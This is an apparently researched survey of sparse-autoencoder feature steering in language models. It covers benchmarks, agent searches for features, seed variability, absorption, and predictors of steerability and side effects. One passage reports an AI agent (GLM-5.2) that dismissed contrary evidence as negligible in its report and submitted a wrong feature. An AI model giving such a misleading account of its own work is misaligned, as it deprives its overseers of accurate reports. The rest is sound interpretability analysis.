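Much of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one: whether a dictionary contains any feature that steers towards a given concept, and whether a typical labelled feature steers towards the concept in its label. The answer to the first may be yes even though the answer to the second is no.

Suppose a labelled feature has a 15 per cent chance of steering towards the concept in its label, and a concept has ten such features. If their chances are independent, at least one of the ten will work about 80 per cent of the time, since $1 - 0.85^{10} = 0.80$. A researcher who tests all ten will therefore usually find one that works, while another using the same dictionary who trusts a single label will usually fail.

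The rate that matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a model to write about the sea can try ten features and keep the best, losing only the time spent on the other nine. Someone who reads hundreds of labels to work out how a model reached an answer cannot test each one that thoroughly, so they depend on how well the typical feature works. The AxBench scores are direct evidence about typical features, and they are discouraging, while the Stack Exchange results are evidence about the best features.

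A user who finds the best feature by trial and error would need to test it on new prompts to check that it didn't score well by chance. Jørgensen and Hansen largely avoided this problem because they ranked features by their activations on tagged posts, not by the judge's grades.

### AI agents that search for features

Searching for features by hand takes time, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do it instead. An agent receives a concept and must find the best single feature for it among 131,072 in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts at layers 9 and 20. In six tasks the concept is a language, and in many of the others it is a type of document, such as a job posting, weather forecast or tax filing.

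The agent writes short texts and sends them to a tool, which returns the most active features or the activations of features that the agent names. It can repeat this as often as it likes within an hour, and then submits one feature. Tan and colleagues compare the submission with an expert reference feature on three scores:

- Rank measures how prominent the feature is among all active features on texts about the concept. Matching the reference gives 100.
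- Activation measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, including confusable ones such as English text about Portuguese. Perfect separation gives 100.
- Steering measures how much the feature brings the concept into the model's answers. GPT-4o rates this from 0 to 4 for steered text, normal text and text steered in a random direction. The score is the gain over the better of the two controls, as a percentage of the full scale.

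If steered answers average 2.5, normal ones 0.3 and random ones 0.5, the steering score is $100 \times (2.5 - 0.5)/4 = 50$. Unlike in AxBench, broken or off-task text doesn't reduce this score, because Tan and colleagues record those problems separately.

They tested ten agents, with three runs of every task. The table shows five of them.

| Feature chosen by | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
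| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The agents nearly matched the reference on activation but reached only about half its steering score. The top four steering scores in the table differ by less than the typical variation between runs, so they don't show which of those agents is best.

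Some agents tested their candidates well. In the task for cats, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that fired strongly on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and the feature fired on those too. The agent concluded that the feature tracked the letters "cat" and chose the reference feature instead. Treating the first feature as a feature for cats would have been the same kind of mistake that Ronge and colleagues found in the "references to coffee" label.

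Other agents ran the right test but misread the result. On one Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that had fired at 3.81 on a Portuguese sentence and at 4.50 on its English translation. GLM-5.2 looked for a feature for reports of clinical symptoms and chose one that fired at 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms in it. GLM-5.2 dismissed that response as negligible in its report. When Tan and colleagues steered with the feature, Gemma answered a request to introduce itself with a rambling patient history.

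A more selective feature was not always better for steering. In the real estate task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected a broad feature because it also fired on some advertisements for other things. Kimi K3 accepted it and got a higher steering score, but 52.5 per cent of the resulting texts broke down, compared with 32.5 per cent for the narrower feature.

The rank score can also be a poor guide to steering. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature had an average rank of about 643 on Portuguese texts, compared with 13 for the reference, so its rank score was only 4. Yet its steering score was 88.8, slightly above the reference's 85.0.

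The expert features also had some advantages. A few came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets, such as the one for cats. For the rest, Tan and colleagues checked candidates on the same texts they later used for the activation score, so the reference's 98.9 is probably too high. The tasks also cover only concepts for which someone had already found a good feature, so the results don't measure how often a search for an arbitrary concept would succeed.

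Tan and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to find features with causal effects, but the agents had no way to test for those effects. Their tool returned only activations, and steering took place after they had submitted their features. For Portuguese, the features that four agents chose produced no Portuguese on six test prompts. An agent that could steer with its candidates on even one prompt would have seen that Gemma still answered in English.

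## Ninety dictionaries compared

Wu et al. and Arad et al. steered with Gemma Scope dictionaries, so their results may partly reflect how Google DeepMind trained those SAEs. In October 2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* applied the AxBench steering test to 90 newly trained dictionaries. The study mainly tested whether dictionaries with more accurate labels steer better, but its data also help show whether a steering result from one dictionary holds for others.

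### Training and steering the 90 dictionaries

The researchers worked with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B. For each model, they trained one SAE for every combination of five architectures and six sparsity levels. The architectures differ mainly in how they keep most features off. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ most active features on each token, while a ReLU SAE relies on a penalty during training. The sparsity levels ranged from about 50 active features per token to about 820. Every SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on about 500 million tokens, and all 30 SAEs for a given model used the same middle layer.

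In each SAE, a language model labelled 1,000 features, and the researchers scored how well the labels predicted activations. They then drew 100 of these features at random and used each one to steer output towards the concept in its label, with ten instructions and six steering factors. They used five of the instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to score it.

This experiment covers 9,000 features, many more than most steering studies. The features were drawn at random from the 1,000 labelled features in each SAE, so each SAE's average extends to those 1,000. It extends to all 16,384 only if the 1,000 were also a random sample, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them.

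The average steering score was 0.133 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.142 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.171 for Qwen, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. These are close to the 0.165 that Wu and colleagues found with Gemma Scope. So typical labelled features also seem to score low in newly trained dictionaries and in a model from another company.

### Ranking dictionaries by labels and by steering

The researchers compared label accuracy with steering using Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Here is an example with four invented SAEs.

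| SAE | Label accuracy | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Four SAEs make six pairs. In four of them (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), the SAE with the better labels also steers better. In the other two, it steers worse. Tau is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{4 - 2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

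Identical rankings would give 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0.

The 90 real SAEs make 4,005 pairs, and tau was 0.298 (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 0.42). The SAE with the better labels therefore steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. Tau was 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 for those with about 160, and slightly negative for those with 520 or more. Tau averaged 0.17 over the six sparsity levels, with an interval that includes zero. Part of the overall association may therefore arise because sparser SAEs tend to have better labels and to steer better. But each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, too few for a reliable estimate.

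Measurement noise probably weakens the association. Suppose a tenth of an SAE's features score 1.3 on every prompt and the others score zero. The true average is 0.13, and an estimate from 100 sampled features has a standard error of $1.3 \times \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 100} \approx 0.04$. Two SAEs with true averages of 0.12 and 0.15 would often be ranked in the wrong order.

Both scores use the same label, which could create some of the association between them. A wrong label will predict activations badly, and steering will also fail to produce the concept the label names. Correcting the label could raise both scores without any change to the SAE.

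Tau also compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't tell a user whether the best-labelled features in one dictionary are the best ones to steer.

### Delta token confidence

The researchers then looked for a way to choose features that steer well. Their score, delta token confidence, measures how much a feature changes the model's certainty about its next word. They ran the model on "From my experience," with and without steering and compared the highest next-token probability in each run:

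$$\Delta C = \log p_{\text{normal}} - \log p_{\text{steered}}$$

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is $\log(0.2/0.6) \approx -1.1$. A negative value means steering made the model more certain. The researchers looked for large changes in either direction.

Arad and colleagues' output score measures whether steering promotes words from a list, while delta token confidence measures any change in the model's certainty. Delta token confidence can therefore detect features whose effects fall outside the list, but it can also detect features that only disrupt the model's predictions. It would miss a feature that replaces one likely word with another of the same probability.

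| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Delta token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper gives the average improvement over the output score as 52.52 per cent. The averages in the table imply improvements of 41, 37 and 13 per cent, or about 30 per cent on average.

Much of the gain over no selection could come from how the researchers chose the final features. They ranked the features, formed several sets from the top of the ranking, steered with each set and kept the best one for each SAE. Some of these sets contained only one to five features from each end of the ranking.

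Choosing the best-scoring set of features raises the average score even when the ranking is useless. Suppose that 20% of a dictionary's features score 1 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.2. If someone orders the features randomly, tries the first one, the first two, and so on up to the first five, and keeps the set with the highest average, the expected result is about 0.38, nearly double the true average. The reported gains were between 2 and 2.5 times.

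The comparison with the output score is fairer, because both methods selected the same number of features. But if the researchers chose the number that worked best for delta token confidence, that method still had an advantage. They could have avoided this by choosing the set on some prompts and scoring it on others, as they did for the steering factors.

### Label accuracy and the gain from selection

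The association disappeared when the researchers compared each SAE's label accuracy with its steering gain, the percentage by which selection raised its steering score.

| SAEs compared | Number | Tau with steering score | Tau with steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 0.22 | −0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 30 | 0.46 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
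| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| About 50 active features | 15 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| About 820 active features | 15 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The last column concerns improvement, not how well the selected features steer, so it does not support the researchers' conclusion that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. If selection doubled the score of every SAE in the four-SAE example, all of them would gain 100 per cent, so label accuracy could not predict the gain. But C would still steer best and B worst, and the tau between label accuracy and steering score would still be 0.33. To support their conclusion, the researchers would need to compare label accuracy with the scores after selection.

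What the gain result does suggest is that accurate labels don't identify the SAEs that benefit most from selection.

### Different features from different seeds

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity between matched features, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

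SAEs with 32,768 features on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features, while SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many unshared features still had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who steered this feature successfully might find nothing similar to steer after retraining the SAE with a new seed.

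DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed. Arad and colleagues' results therefore come from a single seed, even though they sampled every layer of two models.

However, two dictionaries could contain mostly different features and still have the same share of features that steer well. Similarly, two random samples of 1,000 people may have nobody in common but almost the same average height.

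Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of features matched the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Yet in one test, which ablates the features for one category and checks that other categories are unaffected, scores stayed close to the reference at every amount of training data. Scores on other intervention tests varied more, with no steady trend.

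*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives one reason features can change while the overall behaviour stays similar. The researchers built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but not those 20. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the seed affects which set an SAE learns. Steering with one of these directions may therefore have an effect that no single feature in another SAE reproduces.

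Even matched features may have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether ablating a feature changed the output in the same way as ablating its match from another seed. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The study used DINOv2, an image model, so the pattern may not hold in language models.

### Splitting and absorption in larger dictionaries

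All 90 SAEs had the same number of features, so the study could not show how steering changes with dictionary size. Feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to divide broad features into narrower ones, can change the success rate even when users can steer the model towards the same subjects. If five of a dictionary's ten features steer well, the rate is 50 per cent. If a larger dictionary splits one of those five into six narrower features that also steer well, the rate becomes 10 out of 15, or 67 per cent.

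A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a narrower feature already represents the same information. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words starting with L and another for "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but training penalises total activation. The SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the L direction to the "lion" feature's decoder direction and leaving the general feature off.

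Suppose the two directions are at right angles, each has length one, and each feature fires at 1. Without absorption, the penalty is proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$. With full absorption, one feature fires at 1 along a direction of length $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, which gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption also lowers the penalty more generally when one feature always implies another, so training for sparsity encourages absorption.

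Ablating the feature for words starting with L would then have no effect on "lion", but adding its decoder direction could still promote such words. Steering with the "lion" feature would promote both the concept of lions and the letter L.

Splitting may be less of a problem than it seems. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of up to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the decoder directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary. Some general features got worse as dictionaries grew, then recovered in the largest ones.

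This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a particular feature, but much less so for extending a steering success rate to the whole dictionary. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues did not test steering, but they found that more common features were more likely to persist, so the features that persist may not be typical of the other 98 per cent.

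A percentage of features therefore describes one dictionary, and it may be quite different in another, equally valid dictionary for the same model.

### Steering after most features are removed

Changing how SAEs are trained could make their dictionaries depend less on the seed. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a method that made the decoder directions of Gemma 2 2B SAEs more consistent across seeds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights and also measured steering.

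Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 70M, a very small language model. They judged whether a feature had survived training by whether its encoder and decoder directions were sufficiently similar, rather than whether it fired. Without the penalty, all 16,384 features survived. With it, only 1,699 did, or about 10 per cent. The share of surviving features found with all three seeds rose from under 2 per cent without the penalty to about 35 per cent with it.

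To test steering, they drew 300 surviving features at random from each SAE and tried each labelled feature on three prompts. GPT-5.1 judged whether the steered text was more closely related to the label than the unsteered text. Steering succeeded in 6.3 per cent of texts without the penalty (57 of 900) and 13.0 per cent with it (72 of 555).

The totals differ because Jedryszek and Crook left out 115 of the 300 features from the penalised SAE, which had no valid label. A surviving feature picked at random may well be one of these. Counting them as failures gives a success rate of 72 out of 900, or 8.0 per cent. The difference between 6.3 and 8.0 per cent could be due to chance.

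The estimated number of features that steer well also fell, from about 1,040 in the SAE without the penalty (6.3 per cent of 16,384) to about 140 in the penalised one (8.0 per cent of 1,699). These estimates treat the success rates as shares of all features. Many of the lost features may have been near-duplicates, so the range of subjects may have shrunk less than the number of features did. But anyone looking for a feature for a rare subject would probably prefer the SAE without the penalty.

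Removing weak features can raise the average steering result because they are no longer counted. Jedryszek and Crook suggest that removing them helps because they would otherwise interfere with steering. This is hard to accept, since Jedryszek and Crook steered by adding a single decoder direction to the activation. The other features in the dictionary are not used in that calculation, so deleting them cannot change the result.

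The penalty could also have improved the surviving features during training. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and propose comparing the penalised SAE with an ordinary one of about the same size. Another test would be to steer features that appear in both existing SAEs on the same prompts. If the penalised versions did no better, the higher rate would come from the smaller denominator.

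### Fifteen dictionaries in an astronomy model

None of these studies shows how much steering varies when researchers retrain the same SAE with a new seed. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, measured this in AION-1, which processes images of galaxies and other astronomical data. AION-1 is not a language model, so these results only suggest what might happen in the cases above.

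AION-1 receives an image and a map of where survey software detected objects. If the map is shifted, the model greatly underestimates the galaxy's brightness, even though the image is unchanged. Kendiukhov tried to repair the estimate by steering. He trained 15 SAEs across three dictionary sizes and several sparsity levels, with three seeds for some settings. He combined the features in each SAE that responded most to a correct map into one steering direction. He gave all the directions the same length and measured how much of the lost brightness each restored.

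| Steering direction | Lost brightness restored |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| SAE features, worst of 15 dictionaries | 26.0% |
| SAE features, median | 52.2% |
| Difference between average activations | 64.3% |
| SAE features, best of 15 dictionaries | 74.7% |

All 15 dictionaries beat the random direction, so the basic finding that SAE features can steer the model held for every one. The size of the effect carried over much less well. Only two dictionaries beat DiffMean, the method from AxBench that uses the difference between average activations.

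Changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18 percentage points. Three SAEs with 2,048 features and the same sparsity restored 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 per cent of the lost brightness. Kendiukhov notes that his training runs were not exactly repeatable, so some of this variation might appear even with the same seed.

Neither reconstruction quality nor dictionary size predicted which dictionaries would steer well. The dictionary with the best reconstruction left 2.3 per cent of the variance unexplained and restored 53.5 per cent of the brightness. The one that steered best left 6.7 per cent unexplained, and only about a tenth of its features were alive. At the same sparsity, the average brightness restored over three seeds was 57 per cent for 2,048 features, 31 per cent for 8,192 and 59 per cent for 32,768.

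Kendiukhov tested one behaviour at one layer, using a combination of selected features from each SAE. An average over many random features would probably vary less between seeds. But the 90-SAE study trained each combination of model, architecture and sparsity only once, so a difference between any two of its SAEs could come from the seed. Training three SAEs for each of 30 combinations would have taken as much work and shown how large the seed's effect is.

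## Predicting steerability from decoder geometry and cheap statistics

The output score and delta token confidence each require at least one steered run per feature. Khan and colleagues asked whether the arrangement of a dictionary's decoder directions could predict, without any steered runs, which features will respond to gentle steering. If so, researchers could rank every feature in the dictionary from the SAE's weights alone.

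### The smallest coefficient that works

Khan and colleagues define a feature's steerability as the smallest coefficient that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points:

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

Here $B(\alpha, f)$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses when steered with feature $f$ at coefficient $\alpha$. Suppose the model refuses 30 prompts without steering, 34 at a coefficient of 2, 41 at 3 and 60 at 5. The feature's value is then 3, and a lower value means steering with the feature is easier. The grid stops at 20, so the value is undefined for a feature that never raises the refusal rate by 10 points.

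This measure records where an effect begins, but not how large it becomes or over what range of coefficients it lasts. A feature that starts working at a coefficient of 3 and breaks down at 5 would get the same value as one that starts at 3 and works up to 20. In experiments with persona steering vectors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the intended trait grew stronger at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then faded. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes an alternative by Braun, who fits a line to the effects at many coefficients and uses its slope. The slope reflects all the data, but it is hard to interpret when an effect rises and then falls.

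### Crowded and isolated directions

Khan and colleagues describe a feature's surroundings with two numbers. Maximum cosine similarity compares its decoder direction with the closest other direction in the dictionary. Neighbour density is the average cosine similarity to the 50 closest directions:

$$m(f) = \max_{g \ne f} \cos(d_f, d_g) \qquad\qquad D(f) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g \in N_{50}(f)} \cos(d_f, d_g)$$

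A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs of directions, and a GPU can compare them all in seconds.

A feature's steerability might depend on its neighbours because steering along one direction also moves the activation along nearby ones. If two directions have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units along the first moves the activation $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ units along the second. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a feature in a crowded region has a stronger effect when its neighbours also promote refusal, while an isolated feature's effect comes from its own direction alone.

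This can't be literally true, because the neighbours don't enter the calculation when steering adds only one direction. The same was true of the features that Jedryszek and Crook's penalty removed. Density can therefore only be a sign of something in the model. For example, training may place many features in regions that matter to the model's output.

A comparison of two dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B supports this objection. Average neighbour density was 0.194 with 16,384 features and 0.323 with 65,536. If neighbours themselves made steering easier, features in the larger dictionary should have needed smaller coefficients, but the mean was 3.39 in both. (The two samples contain different features, so this is only a rough check.)

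Khan and colleagues offer some evidence for their explanation. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easy features had an average cosine similarity of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard features. But neighbours point roughly the same way as the feature, so the easy features may themselves have pointed towards refusal. Comparing each feature's own direction with the refusal direction would test this without any steering.

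### From the dictionary to the tested features

Khan and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept the 300 features with the highest contrast scores (the share of safety prompts that activate a feature minus the share of neutral texts that do). For the second, they clamped each feature, added up the absolute changes in the model's next-token probabilities, and dropped the feature if the total was below 0.01.

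The second filter removed 225 of the 300 features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and none in Llama 3.1 8B. Exactly 100 features remained in each of the five other Gemma cases. A fixed threshold is unlikely to leave the same number five times, so there was probably another cut. The tested features make up about 0.5 per cent of the dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.2 per cent in Llama.

The selection may also have gone wrong. At layer 20 of the 9B model, where the correlation was strongest, 59 of the 75 tested features never fired on the 99 safety prompts used as a reference. These prompts came from the same pool as the selection prompts, so the 59 features should have had contrast scores of zero or less. The two steps may have counted firing differently. If they didn't, most of the tested features had no obvious connection with safety.

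The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and steerability. A negative value means that crowded features needed smaller coefficients.

| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Features tested | Never reached threshold | Correlation, all features | Correlation, responders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 16,384 | 100 | 12 | −0.206 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 65,536 | 100 | 11 | −0.394 | −0.435 |
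| Gemma 2 2B, 22 | 16,384 | 100 | 27 | −0.222 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 16,384 | 75 | 2 | −0.523 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 36 | 16,384 | 100 | 46 | −0.258 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 131,072 | 300 | 0 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 | 131,072 | 300 | 0 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3 8B, 18 | 32,768 | 113 | 15 | 0.275 | About 0.01 |

### How useful the predictions are

The headline correlation of −0.546 excludes features that never reached the threshold. Excluding them made little difference to that figure, but at layer 22 of the smaller model it more than doubled the correlation, which was only −0.222 with the 27 failures included. If isolation made features hard to steer, these failures should have been among the most isolated, and including them should have strengthened the correlation. A user doesn't know beforehand which features will fail, so the correlation for all features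 is more relevant.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the measures could separate easy features (a value of 3 or less) from hard ones. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen easy feature is predicted to be easier than a randomly chosen hard one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.610 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to 0.822 at layer 20 of the 9B model. But this test also left out the features that never responded, which a user would most want to avoid.

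A regression could not reliably predict the coefficient itself. For features outside the training data, it explained at most 7 per cent of the variation, and at layer 36 of the 9B model it did much worse than guessing the average. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid of coefficients. At layer 20 of the smaller model, 87 of the 88 responsive features had a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. Geometry may therefore help researchers decide which features to try first, but they would still have to search for the right coefficient.

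In the dictionary of 65,536 features, neighbour density, a geometric measure, correlated more strongly with steerability (−0.435) than the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1 did (−0.339). The comparison covers 89 features, too few to be sure which correlation is stronger in general, but density takes almost no compute to calculate.

The refusal measure is also weak. It searches for phrases such as "I cannot", and on 160 completions it found only 57.5 per cent of the refusals that an independent judge found. It mostly missed polite refusals and objections to the question. Khan and colleagues argue that these errors make the reported relationship weaker than the true one. This is right if the errors are unrelated to geometry. But if crowded features tend to produce "I cannot" and isolated ones produce milder objections, the errors could have created part of the correlation.

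Excluding broken text could also have inflated the refusal rate. Khan and colleagues left out about 24 per cent of the completions at layer 20 because they were too repetitive or incoherent. Suppose the model refuses 40 of 100 prompts, and steering makes 20 of the other 60 answers incoherent. Leaving out those 20 raises the refusal rate from 40 per cent to 50 per cent (40 of 80) with no new refusals. Most of the broken text probably came from the highest coefficients, so this would mainly affect features that seemed to need a coefficient of 10 or 20.

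The method also failed at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, where steering broke the text so often that Khan and colleagues excluded the results from their main analysis. They conclude that geometry works best in early to middle layers, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2B model, the correlation among responders was stronger at layer 22 than at layer 20. In Llama, neighbour density predicted steerability slightly better at the deeper layer, while maximum cosine similarity did worse. Because the same coefficients steer more strongly in some layers than in others, the tests can't separate the effect of depth from that of steering strength.

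The relationship was reversed in Qwen3, where crowded features were more likely never to reach the threshold. Among the features that responded, density predicted nothing. Applying the Gemma rule to this dictionary would therefore have favoured the features most likely to fail. Khan and colleagues suspect that the way this SAE was trained caused the reversal, but Llama's SAEs used the same basic training method and showed the usual relationship.

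These results don't extend to the rest of each dictionary. Neighbour density contains no information about refusal, so a tight cluster of French verb features would score as well as a tight cluster of refusal features. If a filter has already linked a set of features to safety, density might show which of them respond first. But the main task in a full dictionary of 16,384 features would be to find the few that affect refusal at all, and density doesn't obviously help with that.

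### Predicting side effects

Crowded features may also have the worst side effects, since steering along them moves the activation along many other directions. Khan and colleagues left this question open, but Evan Duan had already studied it in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), using 300 features from each of four models.

Duan sampled features after removing those that fired almost never or almost always, rather than choosing them for a theme, so the results extend to all features between these limits. But the sampled features fired on 0.9 to 1.7 per cent of contexts on average, while Paulo and colleagues found that most features fire on less than 0.1 per cent of text. We can probably learn little about rare features from this sample.

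The predictors come from four kinds of statistic, none of which requires steering:

- Decoder geometry includes crowding, the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, and the angle between them.
- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the feature fires.
- Co-activation statistics describe which other features fire in the same contexts.
- The direct-logit footprint measures the size and spread of the logit changes read off the decoder direction, much as in the logit lens.

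Duan then added each feature's decoder direction with a coefficient of 1 and measured two things. Stability is the consistency of the effect across contexts. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the logits in context $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ contexts, then

$$S_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\cos(\Delta\ell_i, \overline{\Delta\ell})\right|$$

Suppose steering changes two tokens' logits by (2, 0) in one context and (0, 2) in another. The average change is (1, 1). Each change has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with this average, so the stability is 0.71, whereas it would be 1 if the two changes were identical.

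Collateral change is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the logit change. It counts each of these movements as a side effect, even when the movement helps produce the intended effect. For example, if a bridge feature makes the model write about bridges by activating a later bridge feature, that activation adds to its collateral score.

A regression on all the predictors except activation strength did fairly well on features outside its training data. Across the four models, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with measured stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features that moved. The stability measure used here also penalises effects in opposite directions. The correlation for firing frequency alone never exceeded 0.14 on either measure.

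In a more practical test, Duan trained the regression on some of the features and used it to rank the rest by how cleanly they should steer. Using new text, he then steered the top 25 to 32 features and the same number from the bottom. For GPT-2, he used only the geometry predictors.

| Model | Stability, best predicted | Stability, worst predicted | Collateral, best predicted | Collateral, worst predicted |
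|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Both differences were statistically significant in GPT-2. Only the difference in stability was significant in Pythia, and only the difference in collateral change was significant in Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, the top-ranked features had almost the same collateral score as randomly chosen ones (0.433 and 0.434), so the ranking helped identify features to avoid, but picking from the top was no better than picking at random.

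A coefficient of 1 is also very weak steering. In Gemma, it changed next-token probabilities by an average KL divergence of about 0.001, and Khan and colleagues found that no feature at layer 20 of the same model reached their refusal threshold at a coefficient below 2. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral change had faded at a coefficient of 2, although the advantage in stability remained.

### Why the best predictor differs between models

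Crowding was the best single predictor of collateral change in GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.466, while the direct-logit footprint was best in Pythia and Llama. The best single predictor of stability was crowding in Pythia, the length of the encoder direction in Gemma, and the length of the decoder direction in Llama.

Whether the length of a decoder direction can predict its steering effect depends partly on how researchers built the dictionary. In three of the four dictionaries, all the sampled directions have the same length, so length cannot predict differences in effect size. In Llama's dictionary the lengths vary, and the same coefficient changes the activations more when the direction is longer. Length had a correlation of 0.727 with effect size in that dictionary. Scaling every direction to a length of one would remove this predictor and might make Llama's results look more like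 those of the other models.

The dictionaries also differ in crowding. The average cosine similarity to close neighbours was 0.390 in GPT-2, 0.369 in Pythia, 0.258 in Llama and 0.184 in Gemma. Crowding was a leading predictor in the two most crowded dictionaries, which makes sense if differences at low levels of crowding are mostly noise. But the model, the layer and the type of SAE all changed together, so we can't tell from four cases which of them matters.

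In another test, Duan changed only the dictionary size, from 32,000 to 128,000 features for the same layer of Llama. The regression still worked well, but the gap in collateral change between the features with the best and worst predictions shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Each group had only 25 features, so part of this may be chance.

The GPT-2 result suggests that the two goals conflict. Crowded features chosen because they respond to small coefficients could also disturb more of the model. Testing this would require measuring both outcomes on the same features.

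### Adding neighbours to the steering vector

Features in a crowded region could also be useful together. Some methods combine a hundred or more features into one steering vector. They usually rank features by how differently the features fire on examples with and without the desired behaviour, and keep the top $k$. *Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (NIFS), an August 2026 method, builds on these methods by adding features similar to those already selected.

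NIFS works through the same ranking from the top. For each feature it keeps, it also adds the most similar features among the top $2k$, until it has $k$ in total. It then multiplies each neighbour's strength by its cosine similarity to the closest of the original features, so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.4 gets 40 per cent of its normal strength.

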